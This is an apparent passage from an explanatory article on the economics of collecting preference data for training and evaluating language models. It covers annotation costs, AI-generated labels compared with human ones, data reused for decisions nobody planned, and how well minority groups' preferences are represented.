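The button does best because it separates informed answers from guesses. In this idealised case, the developer could keep asking until somebody gave a definite answer. That would take 2.5 questions on average, cost 6.25 units and remove the whole expected loss of 30. If half the people who know the answer press the button to save effort, each question is worth only 6 units, or 2.4 per unit of cost, so the clearer comparison does slightly better.

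When money is short, the developer should rank purchases by value per unit of cost. Otherwise, the developer should keep buying as long as the next purchase adds more value than it costs. Four repeats give less value per unit of cost than two, but the extra pair adds 5.3 units of value for a cost of 4.

### What an answer costs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that ordinary annotation costs $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes, and fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. Some of the researchers also labelled pairs without pay, so the full cost may have been higher.

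Experts cost much more. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers compared pieces of legal work written by a language model, taking a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison. The researchers valued large-firm lawyers' time at $1,000 an hour and that of lawyers recruited through a data company at $125. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed a median of $90 an hour for mathematics and science roles open to US residents. For law, medicine and finance, the median ranged from $24 on one platform to $300 on another.

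The table applies the lawyers' 1.92 minutes to each hourly rate. It leaves out platform fees and the cost of preparing the responses.

| Annotator | Hourly rate | Cost per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary annotator | – | $0.10–$0.70 |
| Mathematics or science specialist | $90 | $2.88 |
| Lawyer recruited through a data company | $125 | $4.00 |
| Civil rights attorney | $400 | $12.80 |
| Lawyer at a large firm | $1,000 | $32.00 |

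Some judgments take far longer. *Metric Match* (2026) cites tasks that can take oncologists several hours, at rates of up to $500 an hour.

High pay doesn't guarantee accurate answers. In 66.9% of comparisons, the lawyers picked the output that the researchers had designed to be better, which is close to the 70% in the example. Yang and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with the better output usually being longer. Favoring longer outputs may be reasonable, since thorough legal work is often long, but if it is a bias, repeated judgments will reproduce it. Scoring each output against a checklist was worse. It took a median of 4.73 minutes per output and put the outputs in the right order only 54.2% of the time.

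At ordinary prices per answer, the EVPI test will exclude few major releases. If a wrong release would cost $1 million and the developer is 99.9% sure of its choice, the EVPI is $1,000, enough for 2,000 answers at $0.50 each. The test excludes more decisions when the answers come from experts or less is at stake. For a major release, the developer should worry more about whether the answers measure the right thing.

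Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that quality mattered more than volume. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to their initial dataset produced almost no gain, while about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for a reward model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. Annotators who also had guidelines written for each pair, plus search engines and AI assistants for checking facts, raised it by 3.2 points. In the A-or-B decision, one 80%-accurate answer is worth more than two 70%-accurate ones, so paying more than twice as much per answer for tools like these can be worthwhile.

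### Cheaper labels from AI

A language model can also make the comparison in place of a person. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech, a human label cost $0.083 and a GPT-5.2 label cost $0.001. The saving depends on the model. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates at most $0.0025 per example for a model that researchers run themselves, but about $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro, close to the cost of crowdworkers.

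A single AI label may be less accurate than a person's, and different models often make the same mistakes. Liu, Zeng and colleagues relabelled pairs that people had already checked with the help of tools, and measured how often each method agreed with the checked label.

| Who labelled the pair | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
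| AI guided by similar human-labelled pairs, with human curation | 93% | 84% |

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The models' errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth only about two independent votes. The researchers also compared the panel's spread of answers with that of human annotators. By that measure, the panel was as accurate as 2.3 to 3.8 people, depending on the task, and the researchers estimated that an unlimited number of similar models would match only 2.4 to 4.0.

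Suppose the developer choosing between A and B buys 32 AI labels at 0.02 units each, and that together they are worth two independent 70%-accurate answers. The labels cost 0.64 units and provide 8.4 units of value, far more per unit spent than any human answer, but buying thousands more would add almost nothing. The developer should then buy two human answers, which raise the total value to 13.7 units and leave a net gain of 9.1. With human answers alone, the best fixed number is four, for a net gain of 5.7, so the AI labels replace two human answers.

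This calculation assumes that the AI panel's mistakes are independent of people's and don't consistently favour one side. If every model in the panel favours longer responses, and B's responses are longer, the panel's labels may only measure length. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore calls for a set of human labels to estimate and correct the bias. With many AI labels, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the limited size of that human set. The corrected estimate can be more precise than one from human labels alone, but only for some combinations of judge accuracy and true preference rate.

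AI scores can also help choose which comparisons to send to people, though they may save little. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) reports that, in a test on existing judgments, AI scores costing 1% as much as a human judgment reduced the total cost by 3.06%. Another rule for using the same scores cost more than ignoring them.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues give an example with a $50,000 budget. Half buys 50,000 human labels at an assumed $0.50 each, and the other half buys 500,000 AI labels, guided by human ones, at an assumed $0.05 each. The example also includes several million AI labels at $0.01 each, but the first two purchases have already used up the budget. They suggest stopping when another million pairs would raise the average benchmark score by less than a threshold such as 0.3 points. A developer could set that threshold by asking whether 0.3 points would change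 which model it releases.

### Decisions that nobody has listed

The procedure assumes that the developer knows which decisions the data will inform and will make those decisions itself. But other people often reuse preference data for decisions the original developer didn't foresee. Liu, Zeng and colleagues, for example, built their collection of 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources, whose creators couldn't have known about this use.

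Targeted data can be a poor fit for later purposes. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2018) found that data chosen to train one model could make a successor worse than randomly chosen data would. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023), however, concluded that such data generally transfer between transformer language models, although the benefit can still disappear or reverse. Selection also removes material that later users may need. Liu and Zeng's team prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those that annotators couldn't decide, which makes the remaining data less useful for studying contested topics.

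If the developer can name some possible later decisions, it can add up a question's value across them:

$$\text{value}(q) = \sum_j p_j\,\text{EVSI}_j(q)$$

where *p*<sub>j</sub> is the chance that decision *j* will arise. Take the company choosing between models X and Y, which thinks the weight on accuracy is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7. Suppose it may later have to choose between two other models that tie at 0.4, one rated 8 for accuracy and 4 for warmth and the other rated 5 and 6.

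| Question | Value for X or Y | Value for the later decision |
|---|---|---|
| Is the weight above 0.6? | 0.083 | 0.208 |
| Is the weight above 0.4? | 0 | 0.375 |

The question about 0.6 has the higher total value if the later decision is less than 50% likely to arise. Above 50%, the company should ask about 0.4, even though the answer can't affect the decision it faces today.

When somebody else will make the decision, the value of the answers also depends on that person's rule. Suppose a release committee will replace A with B only if B is at least 95% likely to be better. The developer starts with a 30% probability that B is better, and four answers in B's favour would raise it only to 93%. Four answers are therefore worth nothing under the committee's rule, although they are worth 13.7 units to a developer who acts on the probabilities.

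Further answers can increase the expected loss. If the committee is already 96% sure of B, it will choose B, with an expected loss of 4 units. One more answer has a 32% chance of favouring A, which would lower the probability of B to 91% and send the committee back to A. Collecting it therefore raises the expected loss from 4 units to 30. In *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) prove that, for rules that depend only on the probabilities, more informative data never raise the expected loss if it is a concave function of those probabilities, but sometimes do if it is not. The committee's rule does not meet this condition because its expected loss jumps at 95%.

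Iqbal and Rainforth therefore choose data to reduce the loss they expect when the other party applies its own rule. In one simulation, a manufacturer inspects goods from 16 zones before a customer decides whether to accept them. The customer suspects four of the zones and accepts the goods only if at least 80% sure they are good. A standard method stopped inspecting when the manufacturer would have been satisfied, and the customer accepted fewer than 1% of the lots. Their method sent 96% of its first five inspections to the suspected zones, and its average loss was 36% lower than that of the best alternative.

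If several rules are possible, the developer can minimise the average loss across them or the loss under the worst one. Iqbal and Rainforth tested both approaches with two decision-makers who could choose from different candidates. Scoring each measurement by a weighted sum of its value to each decision-maker worked better than designing for either one alone, especially when they had few candidates in common. The developer may not need to know the rule exactly. In a simulated drug trial, designing for the wrong one of two similar regulatory tests reduced the expected benefit by less than 1%. But designing for a regulator who would maximise the company's own expected utility led to no trial being run.

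None of this helps with decisions that nobody has imagined, so the developer can reserve part of the budget for comparisons drawn at random from a wide range of prompts and people. A 20% reserve makes the targeted estimates moderately less precise, raising their variance by 25% and their typical error by about 12%. The right share depends on how often past data have proved useful for unplanned decisions, which a developer can check in its own records.

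The random part also makes the targeted part easier to reuse. If the developer records each comparison's chance of selection, later users can give more weight to the kinds that the targeted part rarely selected. This only works for kinds that had some chance of selection, and the random part ensures that every kind does. Its questions can also expose a fragile decision.

### Groups that seldom change the majority's choice

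This procedure may assign no value to a small group's answers, even if the decision harms its members. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that standard RLHF serves minority groups poorly because it fits one objective to everyone's preferences. Choosing questions by their effect on such an objective could make this worse by leaving these groups out of the data.

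Whether the developer should ask them depends on the losses it has written down. Suppose 90 of every 100 users prefer concise responses and would each lose 1 unit if the default were detailed. The developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the other 10 need detail to use the product safely. If they do, each would lose *L* units if the default were concise. The last column adds another option, a setting that gives these 10 users detailed responses. Building it counts as a loss of 8 units.

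| Loss to each affected user (*L*) | EVPI with one default for everybody | EVPI if the developer can add a setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 12 | 15 | 4 |
| 30 | 45 | 4 |

With a single default, the group's answers have no value until *L* is above 9, because up to that point the majority's combined loss from detailed responses outweighs the group's loss. Above 9, the answers can be very valuable. With the setting available, they have some value in every row, so a developer who forgets to list that option may wrongly conclude that there is no need to ask.

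The calculation can't determine *L*. Counting everyone's preferences equally is a judgement about how much each person's loss matters, and so is giving priority to whichever group fares worst. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) makes this judgement explicit by dividing one budget for human feedback among different kinds of user according to stated priorities for their welfare.

When a small group's answers matter, random sampling may not collect enough of them. If the group makes up about 10% of users, a random sample of 100 would include only about 10 of its members, too few to estimate its preferences precisely. The developer should therefore recruit from the group directly, then weight its answers by its share of users when estimating the average across all users.

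*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) tested a method that accounts for each group and chooses which questions to ask. The paper measures distortion, which is 1 when a group does as well as it would under the best fixed policy for that group, and higher when it does worse. In two studies with six groups each, average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 and 1.07, compared with 1.28 and 1.36 for another method. That other method used passively collected data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing the questions.
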